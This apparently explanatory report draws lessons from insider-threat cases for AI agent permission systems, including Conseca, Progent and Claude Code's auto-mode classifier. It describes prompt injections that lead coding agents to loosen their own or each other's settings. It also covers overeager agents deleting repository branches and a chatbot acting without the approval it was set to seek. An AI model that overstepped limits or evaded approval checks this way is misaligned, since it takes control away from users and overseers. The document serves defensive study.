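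When an explanation did not satisfy staff, Kerviel produced documents. The inspectors identified seven forged emails, most of them supposedly from other banks with details of trades. They searched Société Générale's email archive for the original messages and found none. The archive had been available all along, but the staff who received the forgeries accepted them from Kerviel without checking it.

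### What outside sources would have shown

The last alert began on 7 January 2008, when eight fictitious trades produced an implausibly large exposure to one small broker. An employee asked Kerviel for an explanation and later admitted to the inspectors she had not understood his answer. He cancelled the trades on 9 January, the warning disappeared from the daily risk report, and the risk team considered the problem solved.

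But on 8 January the back office had sent a copy of its data to the accountants who calculated how much capital the bank must hold, and Kerviel's cancellation did not change that copy. On 15 January the accountants found that the eight trades added about €3 billion to one of the measures behind the capital requirement. For three days they and their colleagues exchanged emails and held meetings with Kerviel, who claimed that the true counterparty was a different bank and forwarded a forged message as proof. A middle-office employee, relying on earlier forged papers, vouched for the original trades. On 18 January a manager suggested calling the bank Kerviel had named, and the call the next day revealed that the trade did not exist.

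A call to the broker on 8 January would presumably have shown the same thing. Kerviel was then still building the position that caused the loss, and the bank would have discovered the position while it still had the previous year's €1.5 billion gain.

Useful records from outside the bank existed well before January. The brokerage that cleared the bank's futures sent a daily statement of the deposits it required, and one account on the statement served only Kerviel's main portfolio. That portfolio accounted for an average of a quarter of the bank's net deposits there from April 2007, and up to 60% in early November. The deposits depended on real contracts, so false entries in the bank's trading system could not reduce them. The staff who received the statement were responsible for covering the total and did not know that the account was his.

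In November 2007 the derivatives exchange Eurex also wrote to ask about his strategy, and mentioned a purchase worth nearly €1.2 billion within two hours. The compliance department replied with Kerviel's explanations and sent a copy to his manager, who did not investigate. (Eurex had the direction of his positions wrong, so an outside source can be mistaken and still ask the right question.)

It is easy in hindsight to pick out 39 alerts from the many discrepancies that a busy trading floor produces. Trading volumes on the desk had doubled in a year and the middle office was short of staff, so a telephone call about every discrepancy was probably unrealistic. Random checks would have been cheaper. Suppose the bank had chosen one explanation in twenty at random and verified it with somebody other than the trader, and suppose any such check on a directly linked alert would have exposed Kerviel.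 The chance of catching him over 39 alerts would then have been

1 − 0.95³⁹ ≈ 0.86

Checking one explanation in ten raises the chance to about 98%. Some checks would have failed, for instance where the supposed counterparty was a subsidiary that did not exchange confirmations with the bank. Still, even a low rate of independent checks is likely to catch a trader who has to give dozens of false explanations, provided he cannot predict which explanations the bank will check.

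The bank investigated itself, and it had an interest in showing that senior managers knew nothing. The regulator agreed that they had not known about the weaknesses in the controls, but still held the bank responsible. When a labour court awarded Kerviel compensation in 2016, his lawyer said the ruling recognised that the bank "knew everything about his activities", according to Business Standard. The bank called the ruling incomprehensible, and a Paris appeals court sided with it in 2018. If managers did know more than they admitted, better checks by junior staff might have achieved less than the calculation suggests.

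### Snowden and the two-person rule

Snowden was a system administrator for an NSA contractor in Hawaii. System administrators maintain and configure computers, so they can usually open files they have no need to read. According to The Washington Times (2013), the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, told Congress that the agency had about 1,000 system administrators. The US Defense Department's inspector general later said that Snowden took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents over ten months. Rappler reported that, according to Alexander, no red flags had gone up.

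Snowden may also have used other people's access. In November 2013 Reuters cited unnamed sources who said he had persuaded 20 to 25 colleagues to give him their passwords by telling them he needed them for his work. Snowden denied it in January 2014, saying he had never stolen passwords or tricked an army of co-workers. The next month the NSA told Congress in a memo that one civilian employee had typed a password at Snowden's computer and Snowden had captured it. Even one password obtained this way can undermine a control that requires two people, because a system that checks for two accounts will count two people even if one person is using both.

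The NSA responded with a two-person rule for administrators, which officials described in different ways. In Alexander's account, quoted by the security researcher Bruce Schneier in *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*, an administrator could access or move key information only with another administrator present, and a two-person team had to enter server rooms together. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA to implement 'two-man rule' in wake of Snowden leak* described a second person who approves any attempt to access sensitive information. Someone standing next to an administrator can see which files the administrator copies, while someone approving a request from elsewhere may have only the administrator's stated reason to go on.

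Schneier estimated in *Protecting Against Leakers* that two-person control can double personnel costs, and thought it better to reduce the number of people an organisation has to trust. Alexander planned to cut the number of administrators by 90%. If he had cut 1,000 administrators to 100, the agency could have paired each remaining one with a second person and still employed only 200, assuming that software could take over the rest of the work.

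The rollout went slowly. Alexander spoke of some 15,000 sites to fix. In June 2015 the NSA told Congress that it had completed 34 of the 40 security measures it had begun after the leak. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) examined seven of the 40 and judged two effective, two partly in place and three ineffective. Two-person access to data centres and machine rooms was among those partly in place, and the auditors found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited.

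The NSA also reported that it had reduced the number of people with privileged access, but the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General found that the agency had not known how many there were at the time of the leak. Officials had counted them in a spreadsheet that they no longer had. They had removed access from some users, let them ask for it back, and reported the difference between the earlier, unsupported figure and the number who re-enrolled as a reduction. The number then rose steadily. Some of the internal reports that described a measure as complete were dated after the agency had declared it complete. The NSA replied that it had acted quickly in an emergency and had greatly reduced its risks, and the auditors accepted that some risks had fallen.

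In this case the NSA itself had an interest in the result. It designed the safeguards, decided what counted as finishing them and supplied the figures to Congress. The auditors learned more because they visited the buildings and tried the equipment.

The physical part of the two-person rule remained incomplete for years. Defense One (2019) reported that the NSA's inspector general had found data centres and equipment rooms without proper two-person controls, and *NSA OIG Report Card to Congress Highlights Insider Threat Program Issues* (Burgess, 2022) listed the same shortcoming. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* for mid-2021 found that a separate system, used to choose where to collect intelligence, had too few staff to carry out two-person checks consistently.

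Carnegie Mellon University's CERT programme, which studies insider cases, advises organisations in its *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats* to enforce separation of duties and least privilege, and to apply stricter access controls and monitoring to privileged users than to others. Least privilege would make the two-person rule less burdensome, because an administrator who cannot open the files does not need a colleague's supervision to prevent misuse of them.

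### Sharp's place on the team investigating Sharp

Sharp was a senior developer with access to Ubiquiti's cloud servers and source code. In December 2020, while applying for a job elsewhere, he used his administrative access to download gigabytes of confidential data. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison* (2023) describes the case without naming the company, and Bloomberg Law's *Engineer Gets 6 Years After Saying His Theft Made Ubiquiti Safer* (2023) identifies it as Ubiquiti.

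Sharp also altered the company's log retention policies, which set how long a system keeps its records before deleting them. Someone who can shorten that period can make evidence disappear without editing any entries, and the deletion will look routine. He also renamed session files to make colleagues look responsible. Zhao's proof that an agent's own log cannot clear it assumed that the agent might leave things out but would never invent them. Sharp did both, so Ubiquiti could draw the wrong conclusion from its records about who was guilty as well as about what had happened.

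In January 2021 Ubiquiti put Sharp on the team repairing the damage. While on that team, he sent the company an anonymous ransom note demanding 50 bitcoin, then worth about $1.9 million, to return the data and reveal a supposed remaining weakness. The company refused to pay, and he published some of the files.

This kind of investigation is also a decision about permissions, because it determines whose access the company will revoke. Sharp wanted his employer to keep treating him as a trusted engineer. Someone on the investigating team would normally learn what evidence survived and whom the company suspected, and could suggest other explanations.

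Sharp had used a commercial VPN to hide his location, but a brief outage of his home internet during the theft exposed his real IP address, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The FBI searched his home in March 2021. Days later he posed as a whistleblower who had worked on the company's response to the breach, and told journalists that an unknown attacker had gained full control of its cloud accounts. Ubiquiti's share price fell about 20% after the stories appeared, a loss of more than $4 billion in market value. At his sentencing he claimed the theft had begun as an unsanctioned security drill. The judge rejected this and sentenced him to six years in prison.

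A company could prevent much of this by sending copies of its logs to an account where its developers cannot change the logs or how long they are kept. Keeping Sharp off the investigation would have been harder. The people who understand a system best usually have access to it, so they are all possible suspects after a breach through an administrator's account. A small company that excludes them all may have nobody left to do the repairs. It can instead let them fix the servers while somebody from outside collects and interprets the evidence.

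### Motives, evidence and agents

Kerviel stood to earn a larger bonus, though the inspectors found no sign that he had embezzled money. Sharp wanted a ransom. Snowden said he acted to inform the public about surveillance. A control aimed at any one of these motives would have missed at least one of the others. For example, smaller bonuses might have discouraged Kerviel but would not have affected Snowden.

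Some of CERT's guidance does concern motives. It advises employers to watch for suspicious or disruptive behaviour from the hiring process onwards and to deal with grievances at work before they lead to sabotage. This advice has no obvious equivalent for an AI agent, which has no salary, career or record of disputes with its manager. The agent also doesn't face the punishment that Dykstra counted among the safeguards on human colleagues. But its training may have rewarded it for finishing tasks, which could lead it to favour whatever explanation gets a request approved.

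Société Générale's managers asked Kerviel four times to take time off and accepted his excuses. Allfirst had also failed to enforce compulsory holidays properly. A compulsory holiday works even if nobody knows the employee's motive, and a company could similarly pause an agent and give its work to another. But this achieves little if the second agent starts from the first one's notes, because it inherits the first one's account of the work.

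Kerviel was also limited by his own time. The inspectors thought that maintaining so many false trades probably took a lot of work on top of his legitimate job, and that his assistant could have helped with it. An agent can write explanations far faster than people can check them. If it gives each team a plausible answer to that team's question, only someone who collects the answers in one place will see the contradictions, as Société Générale's inspectors did after the loss.

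Other lessons depend only on who controls the evidence. The telephone call to the bank that Kerviel had named and the copy of the data that he could not alter would have worked just as well if the eight trades had been an honest mistake. An agent that doesn't intend to deceive can still delete a failed test because it looks like clutter, or give a confident but wrong reason for an error. An approver who accepts that reason will grant the permission just as if the agent had lied. Sharp's case applies almost directly to agents. Developers often ask the agent that caused a fault to find out what went wrong, because it already has the relevant files open, and its answer may decide whether it keeps its access.

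The human approver's motives also still matter. The controllers at Société Générale did not share in Kerviel's profits, but they had too much work and could close an alert by accepting his answer. A person clearing a long queue of requests from agents is under the same pressure and can approve too much even if the agents have no motives of their own.

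## Who writes an agent's permission rules

The risk that an agent will edit its own permission rules is especially high for coding agents, because their job is to edit files and many keep those rules in a text file on the same computer.

In August 2025 Microsoft fixed a flaw of this kind in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Text planted in material that Copilot read, known as a prompt injection, could lead it to change its own settings so that it no longer asked the user before acting (Willison, *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, 2025). Microsoft rated the flaw Important (GCVE, *MSRC_CVE-2025-53773*, 2025), and its entry in the public register of vulnerabilities gives it a severity of 7.8 out of 10 (MITRE, *CVE-2025-53773*). Spain's cybersecurity institute lists Visual Studio 2022 as affected from version 17.14.0 until version 17.14.12 (INCIBE, *CVE-2025-53773*, 2025).

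The following month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that two coding agents on one computer could be tricked into changing each other's settings. Willison noted that by then, sensibly designed agents could no longer edit their own settings. But that restriction doesn't stop a second agent with access to the same files from editing them, so a fix has to protect the settings from every program the agents can run.

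### Locking the settings

The first step is to keep the settings where the agent cannot write. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally runs commands in a sandbox, a boundary that the operating system enforces. By default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex can write only to the project folder and some temporary folders. A user's main settings file is outside those folders. Codex can also read settings from a subfolder of the project, so the sandbox makes that subfolder read-only, along with the one that holds the project's version history. A user who turns the sandbox off loses this protection.

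Anthropic takes a similar approach in its coding agent, Claude Code, which has a list of protected locations. Claude Code does not automatically approve writes to these locations, except in a mode that skips nearly all checks and in some planning sessions.

The second step is to decide which settings take precedence when they conflict. Claude Code gives priority to managed settings, which an organisation deploys to its developers' machines. Options typed at startup come next, followed by the user's private settings for the project, the project's shared settings, and the user's general settings. On Linux, the managed file is in a system directory. Snowflake's coding agent uses the same arrangement, and Snowflake's *Managed settings (organization policy)* specifies that only an administrator can write to the directory.

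Despite this order, Claude Code combines lists instead of choosing between them. If the organisation's file allows two commands and the project's file allows a third, the agent may run all three. Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* describes a separate setting that prevents this by making Claude Code ignore every permission rule outside the managed settings. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* similarly distinguishes an administrator's defaults, which Codex users can change during a session, from an administrator's requirements, which they cannot override.

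A developer with administrator rights can still edit the managed file, and an agent that runs outside a sandbox under that developer's account could presumably do so too. Managed settings also apply only to the product that reads them, so locking down Claude Code does not restrict another agent on the same machine.

The third step deals with settings that arrive inside a project. Developers often download projects from strangers, and these can contain settings files. Claude Code ignores any such file that would start it in the mode that skips nearly all checks, or in auto mode, where a second model reviews actions in the user's place. Until version 2.1.257, a project's settings file could still turn on the first of these modes. A project's allow rules take effect only after the user declares trust in the folder, but its deny rules apply immediately. Codex loads a project's settings only if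 the user trusts the project, according to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*.

This third safeguard applies when the agent reads the file, regardless of whether a stranger, the agent or a second agent wrote it. The file can restrict the agent freely but cannot loosen its most important limits. This is somewhat inconvenient for teams, which cannot use the project's shared file to turn on auto mode for all their members.

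### Conseca and rules for a single task

Even if an agent cannot edit its permission file, someone still has to write good rules. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) argue in *Contextual Agent Security* that people cannot write these rules by hand for an agent that handles any task a user thinks of. For example, the agent should be allowed to delete emails when the user wants to clear out junk, but not when the user wants a summary. A fixed rule will be too strict for the first task or too loose for the second, and asking the user about every action leads to fatigue and careless approvals.

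Developers or model-based tools can write the rules in advance for each application and each purpose a user might have. *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) proposes CSAgent, a system in which they write the rules during the application's development and so have to anticipate users' purposes.

Tsai and Bagdasarian's system, Conseca, has a language model write new rules for each task. The model receives the user's request, the documentation for the agent's tools, and context the developer has chosen to trust. In the prototype, this context included the date, the names of files and folders, and the users' email addresses, but not the contents of any file or email. Instructions planted in an email therefore cannot reach the model that writes the rules. The rules specify whether the agent may use each tool and under what conditions, with a reason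 in plain English. An ordinary program then checks every action against the rules.

The researchers tested an agent on 20 office tasks, such as backing up important files by email, and ran each arrangement five times.

| Rules | Tasks completed out of 20 (average) | Blocked inappropriate forwarding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed, everything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |
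| Fixed, no changes to anything | 0 | Yes |

The last column covers a test with a planted email that asked the reader to forward messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to an employee. Without rules, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort email. With Conseca, it could forward them only when the user had asked it to carry out the tasks in urgent emails.

With Conseca, the agent completed two fewer tasks out of 20 than with no rules. The comparison with the strictest rules means little because every task required the agent to write something, so it was bound to score zero under those rules. The security result is based on one planted message, and Tsai and Bagdasarian call their results preliminary.

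They also name two limits that better engineering would not fully remove. First, the rules can be only as good as the model's understanding of what the user wants and what the task requires. Second, a model that cannot read emails cannot predict what an email will require. For example, if the user asks the agent to do whatever their manager's latest message requests, the model has to write the rules without knowing what the message says.

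### Progent and rules that change during a task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that addresses this second limit by letting the rules change as the agent learns more. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first rules allow only a search for that email. To complete the list, the agent must summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's account on the messaging service Slack, so it now needs permission to read emails and post messages. One of the emails it then reads contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. The legitimate request and the attack both arrive by email and require new permissions.

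Progent handles this by treating looser and tighter rules differently. A model proposes new rules, and a solver, a program that settles questions of formal logic, compares them with the old ones. Write A(P) for the set of all actions that the rules P allow. The new rules P′ take effect automatically if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that they allow nothing the old rules did not. Limiting Slack messages to the user's own account passes this test. Adding permission to send email fails it, so the change goes to an approver. A change that removes ten permissions and adds one also fails. Whatever a planted instruction persuades the model to propose, the agent gains no new permission until the approver agrees.

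| | Conseca | Progent |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | A model that sees only trusted context | A model, first from the user's request and later also from what the agent reads; people can add fixed rules |
| Who may change them during a task | Nobody, in the prototype | The model may tighten them; loosening requires approval |
| Who checks the rules | The user beforehand, if the developer asks for this; auditors afterwards | A solver identifies changes that loosen the rules, and the approver decides on those |
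| Who checks each action | A program | A program |

The approver can be a person, or a setting that either accepts all changes or refuses them all. Shi and colleagues tested the options on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated banking, travel and office tasks with planted instructions.

| Arrangement on AgentDojo | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First rules only, never changed | 2.5% |
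| Progent, every change accepted | 1.0% |
| Progent, a person reviews the first rules and every loosening | 0% |

On a second collection, ASB, Progent reduced successful attacks from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about as many tasks as before on both.

On AgentDojo, 37.4 of the 38.9 percentage points of improvement came from the first set of rules, which the model wrote before it had read anything an attacker could have altered. This is good evidence for Conseca's approach of writing rules from trusted context, at least where the user's request makes the task clear.

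The 1.0% result does not test the approval step, because the approver accepted everything. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, a 2026 critique, warns that hostile text in a tool's output may lead Progent's update mechanism to relax the rules. The critique is right about this setting, because nothing would stop a bad proposal once the model had made it. However, Shi and colleagues tried three attacks on the update mechanism with the same approver, and these succeeded only slightly more often than ordinary attacks.

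The 0% result has the opposite weakness because the researchers assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, who would never allow payments to arbitrary recipients and would reject any attempt to add an attacker's address. A real user is probably between this reviewer and one who accepts everything. Only 6% of the changes on AgentDojo loosened the rules, so a careful user would have few such changes to read.

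Most failures on ASB involved hostile tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. The model that writes the rules relies on these descriptions, so whoever supplies a tool also supplies some of the evidence for permitting its use.

### A rule wider than the task

Suppose the company in the opening example asks its agent to email a weekly error report to the data team. The agent can read customer records but cannot send email, so the model that drafts its rules proposes a new rule. The task requires only one address, but the rule would let the agent email all 2,000 addresses at the company. The model's stated reason is that the agent has to send the report to colleagues.

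| Proposed rule for sending email | Addresses allowed | Solver's result |
|---|---|---|
| The data team's address | 1 | Looser than before |
| Any address at the company | 2,000 | Looser than before |
| Any address | No limit | Looser than before |

The solver gives the same result for all three rules because it compares the new rules with the old ones, not with the task. The unnecessary permissions are those in A(P′) but not in N, the set of actions the task requires, and nobody has written N down in a form a solver could use. The approver therefore has to judge which permissions are unnecessary, but the model's explanation is equally true of the first two rules.

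Conseca's published sample contains a mismatch of this sort. The user, Alice, asks the agent to answer urgent work emails. The model's explanation limits recipients to the users on the work email list, but the rule itself accepts any address at the work domain. A user who approved this rule after reading only the explanation would have allowed more recipients than they realised. Tsai and Bagdasarian leave it to experts, or perhaps to software, to check that explanations match rules.

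The wider rule also saves the approver trouble. If the agent later needs to write to five other colleagues, the narrow rule produces up to five more requests and the wide rule produces none. A manager tired of requests may well prefer the wide rule, and will then take the drop in requests as a sign that the system is working well.

Progent's check has a related gap at the start of a task. Unless a person reviews the first rules, they take effect automatically, and the solver has no earlier rules to compare them with. If they allow 2,000 addresses, the agent can use any of them without triggering a check. Progent assumes an honest user and an attacker who can alter only what the agent reads. Under that assumption, the first rules are the safest ones. The assumption does not cover a model that tends to write generous rules for an agent running on the same model. In the main experiments, OpenAI's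 GPT-4o both wrote the rules and ran the agent.

Fixed rules written by people reduce the risk. Progent lets an organisation forbid all email outside the company, and no rule for a particular task can override that ban. The ban would exclude the third rule in the table but not the second. The interface could also show the approver an example of what the new rule would permit, such as an email to the chief executive. A solver can usually produce such an example when it finds that one set of rules allows more than another, and the example would be more informative than the model's explanation.

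### What products ask and what they enforce

Even a well-drafted rule protects the user only if the product applies it as described. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems, including Conseca and Progent, and tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They gave each agent access to a test email account or folder where the product allowed it, asked it to do simple tasks under each available setting, and tried to withdraw the access afterward.

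| Product | What the user could choose | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude (chatbot) | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | Under "Needs approval", it sometimes created an email draft without asking |
| Claude Cowork (desktop agent) | Whether to grant access to a folder | They found no way to withdraw the access within the app, and reopened sessions still had it |
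| ChatGPT, chat mode | Whether to approve each action | It always asked, with no way to approve in advance |
| ChatGPT, agent mode (remote browser) | Nothing | It opened Gmail without the permission that chat mode required |
| Codex | Whether a model reviews requests in the user's place; off by default | The choice covered every tool in the session |

The Claude chatbot's behaviour comes closest to indirect self-approval. When the researchers asked why it had not requested approval, it replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. This explanation may be wrong, because the researchers could not see the product's internal workings. They reproduced the behaviour at least three times and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. An email draft is harmless and easy to delete, but a user who selects "Needs approval" expects to make the decision, and here software made it based on its reading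 of the user's words. The only stricter setting was to block the tool.

Codex also lets a model approve requests, but it discloses this and leaves the choice to the user. This difference matters for separation of duty because a user who knows a model is reviewing requests can decide which tasks to trust it with.

Twelve of the 21 research systems reduced the work of writing rules, and five of those, including Conseca, predicted the rules without asking the user to specify any. But only six of the 21 clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. Lacking that option matters less for Conseca, whose rules apply to a single task, than for systems that turn one answer into a standing rule. Michael and Roesner found that two systems, including CSAgent, updated their rules based on users' decisions to allow or deny actions and gave users no way to prevent or reverse the updates.

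## Claude Code's approver, which does not read the agent's arguments

Claude Code at first asked its user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. It describes an alternative, auto mode, in which a classifier decides in the user's place. The classifier is a language model instructed to tell safe actions from dangerous ones. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans from 14 August 2026. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that sessions on every plan start in auto mode from version 2.1.283.

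Anthropic's reason was approval fatigue. People who must approve many requests stop paying close attention to them, and some look for ways to avoid them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written rules that approved some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules approved every program in a language such as Python, and such programs can do almost anything. CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) reports a survey of 203 users of coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved some kind of action without close review.

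Most of the incidents that worried Anthropic involved no attacker. In one from its internal log, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches from a shared code repository. In another, an agent tried to alter a production database. Anthropic calls such agents overeager, meaning they try to finish the user's task but go further than the user would allow.

### Three tiers and a two-stage classifier

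Most actions never reach the classifier, because Claude Code first sorts them into three tiers.

| Tier | Actions | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading and searching files, and anything the user's own rules allow | Claude Code allows them |
| 2 | Writing and editing files inside the project folder | Claude Code allows them, since the user can review the changes later through version control |
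| 3 | Shell commands, web requests, external tools, starting a subagent, changes outside the project | The classifier decides |

Auto mode ignores user rules that are broad enough to let any code run, because otherwise the most dangerous commands would skip the classifier. Anthropic warns that its list of such rules is bound to be incomplete.

For an action in the last tier, the model first gives a one-word verdict and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the model receives the same material again and reasons at length before deciding. Few actions need this slow, compute-heavy reasoning.

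The instructions contain more than twenty rules about what to block. Some cover destroying data or sending it outside the organisation. Others cover weakening security, for instance by turning off logs (as Sharp in effect did at Ubiquiti) or changing the agent's own permission settings. The user can authorize many of these actions, but the request has to cover the action itself, and anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorized. If a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, the classifier should block the cancellation, because the job may belong to somebody else. By August Anthropic had added a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, which includes sending code or secrets outside the organisation.

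When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way instead of working around the refusal. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or ends the process if there is no user to ask.

### What Claude Code withholds from the classifier

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls (its commands and other actions). Claude Code removes the agent's prose, including the short descriptions the agent attaches to its actions. It also removes tool results, such as the contents of files and web pages.

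Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent cannot persuade the approver. An agent might write that the user had implicitly approved an action, or that a file it wants to delete is certainly its own. Anthropic also removes tool results, because planted instructions usually arrive in them. Those instructions can still mislead the agent, so a separate program scans the results before the agent reads them and adds a warning to anything suspicious.

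Anthropic also tested giving the classifier the agent's messages and the tool results as well, but it then performed worse on Anthropic's set of real overeager actions. Anthropic suggests that a shorter transcript is easier to read and leaves the agent's framing less room to influence the verdict. The test does not separate these two explanations. Adding the same amount of neutral text would have shown how much of the decline came from length alone. When Anthropic gave the classifier only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

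Claude Code's classifier can do without the agent's arguments because it sees the user's messages, which the agent didn't write, and the command, which is the action itself. This is better evidence than the committee overseeing Allfirst's market risks had, and the manager in the opening example had only a description of past actions. Because the agent writes the command, the classifier's instructions tell it to work out what the command would actually do. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier should judge the contents of the script.

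Still, an approver that ignores the agent's arguments also misses good ones. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete duplicate customer records. The agent searches the database, finds 38 duplicates and issues a command to delete them by record number. The classifier has the request and the command but not the search results, so it can't determine whether those numbers belong to duplicates. It may block a correct deletion or allow a mistaken one. Anthropic acknowledges this problem and accepts it in order to resist planted instructions. An explanation from the agent of where the numbers came from would help only if it were true.

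### Delegation to subagents

An agent can hand part of its work to a subagent, which is another instance with its own conversation. In that conversation, the parent agent's instructions appear where a user's request would normally be. A classifier that saw only the subagent's conversation would treat those instructions as the user's, so the parent could get approval for an action the user never requested.

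To prevent this, the classifier checks the assignment at hand-over, while the user's real request is still in view, and can refuse it. It checks again when the subagent finishes, reviewing all of the subagent's actions, because planted text may have misled the subagent while it worked. This second check comes after the subagent has acted, and it can only attach a warning to the results. The warning goes to the parent agent, not to a person.

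*Ajar* (2026), which measures how much various defences let agents do, shows why the position of an instruction matters. To get auto mode's verdict on particular tool calls, the researchers used the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, to tell the agent to make those calls. When they put the same instruction in the user's input instead, auto mode allowed every call they presented. Anthropic partly intended this, because users are entitled to ask for things. But it also means anyone who can write in the user's place gains much of the user's authority.

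### The March figures and misread consent

Anthropic published error rates for the fast filter alone and for both stages together.

| Test set | Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless actions blocked (false positives) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions let through (false negatives) | 6.6% | 17% |
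| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | Dangerous actions let through (false negatives) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage can only release actions that the fast filter has flagged. Let m be the share of dangerous actions that the filter misses and r the share of correctly flagged ones that reasoning then releases. The combined false-negative rate is

m + (1 − m)r

With m = 6.6% and a combined rate of 17%, r is about 11%. The reasoning stage also released about 95% of the harmless actions that the filter had flagged, which is why Anthropic uses it. But most of the overeager actions that got through had been correctly flagged by the filter and were then released by the reasoning stage.

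The 17% is about nine actions out of 52. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The sample also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so it leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. For example, it took a request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to the code) as consent to overwrite the repository's history. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action once before. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good.

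Withholding the agent's prose does not help with these misses, because the user's own words mislead the classifier. A vague request can cover many actions, so the agent picks one and the classifier has to guess whether the user would have agreed to it.

### Users and the classifier on the same commands

By August, Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts. But they rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed for whole tasks. This suggests that people read plans more closely than commands, although they may also reject a plan because they dislike the design. The 97% approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, since most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them.

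An experiment provides better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, whatever the tester decided. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them.

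Anthropic's counts also show how often the two agreed.

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If a command had needed approval from both the testers and the classifier, the share caught would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers rarely refused a command, and the classifier also blocked most of the ones they did refuse. Their errors were also slightly correlated, since 110 commands got past both, compared with about 100 if their mistakes had been unrelated.

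Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's refusal rate did not change with session length. Fatigue may explain the testers' decline, but the later group may also have been less careful from the start, because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code or customers at risk. A developer whose own database is at risk may check more carefully, but the testers may also have been more careful than usual because they knew someone was evaluating them. The experiment is good evidence that people clicking through routine prompts catch very little, but it does not measure how the classifier would compare with an owner who is paying attention. In March, Anthropic had written that auto mode was "arguably a regression"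 for someone who carefully reviews every action.

The 89% is also not evidence of an improvement over the 83% implied by the March figures. The study used clearly dangerous commands, while the overeager actions came from real work, and judging them often depended on what the user had meant.

### Production sessions and the Apollo retest

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It had a model grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged, all from users who had agreed to share their data, for the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Of the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database.

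These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how often the safety systems flagged each kind of session. Hypothetically, if the systems had flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, the rates among all sessions of each kind would be 0.063% and 0.072%, and auto mode would look slightly worse.

Users also chose their own mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's website about three customers, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who turns off auto mode and checks each action by hand when working on production infrastructure. If many users do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious harm even if both approvers are equally good.

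Vorwerck also reports Gusto's finding that about 10% of its sessions included a denial, and treats this as evidence that the classifier is doing useful work. It might be, but false alarms alone could produce the same figure. At the March rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless tool calls has about a 10% chance of at least one mistaken block:

1 − 0.996²⁶ ≈ 0.10

To judge the classifier from its denials, Gusto would have to know how many of the blocked actions were really dangerous.

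Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. It gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Apollo then retested it on attacks that Anthropic never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

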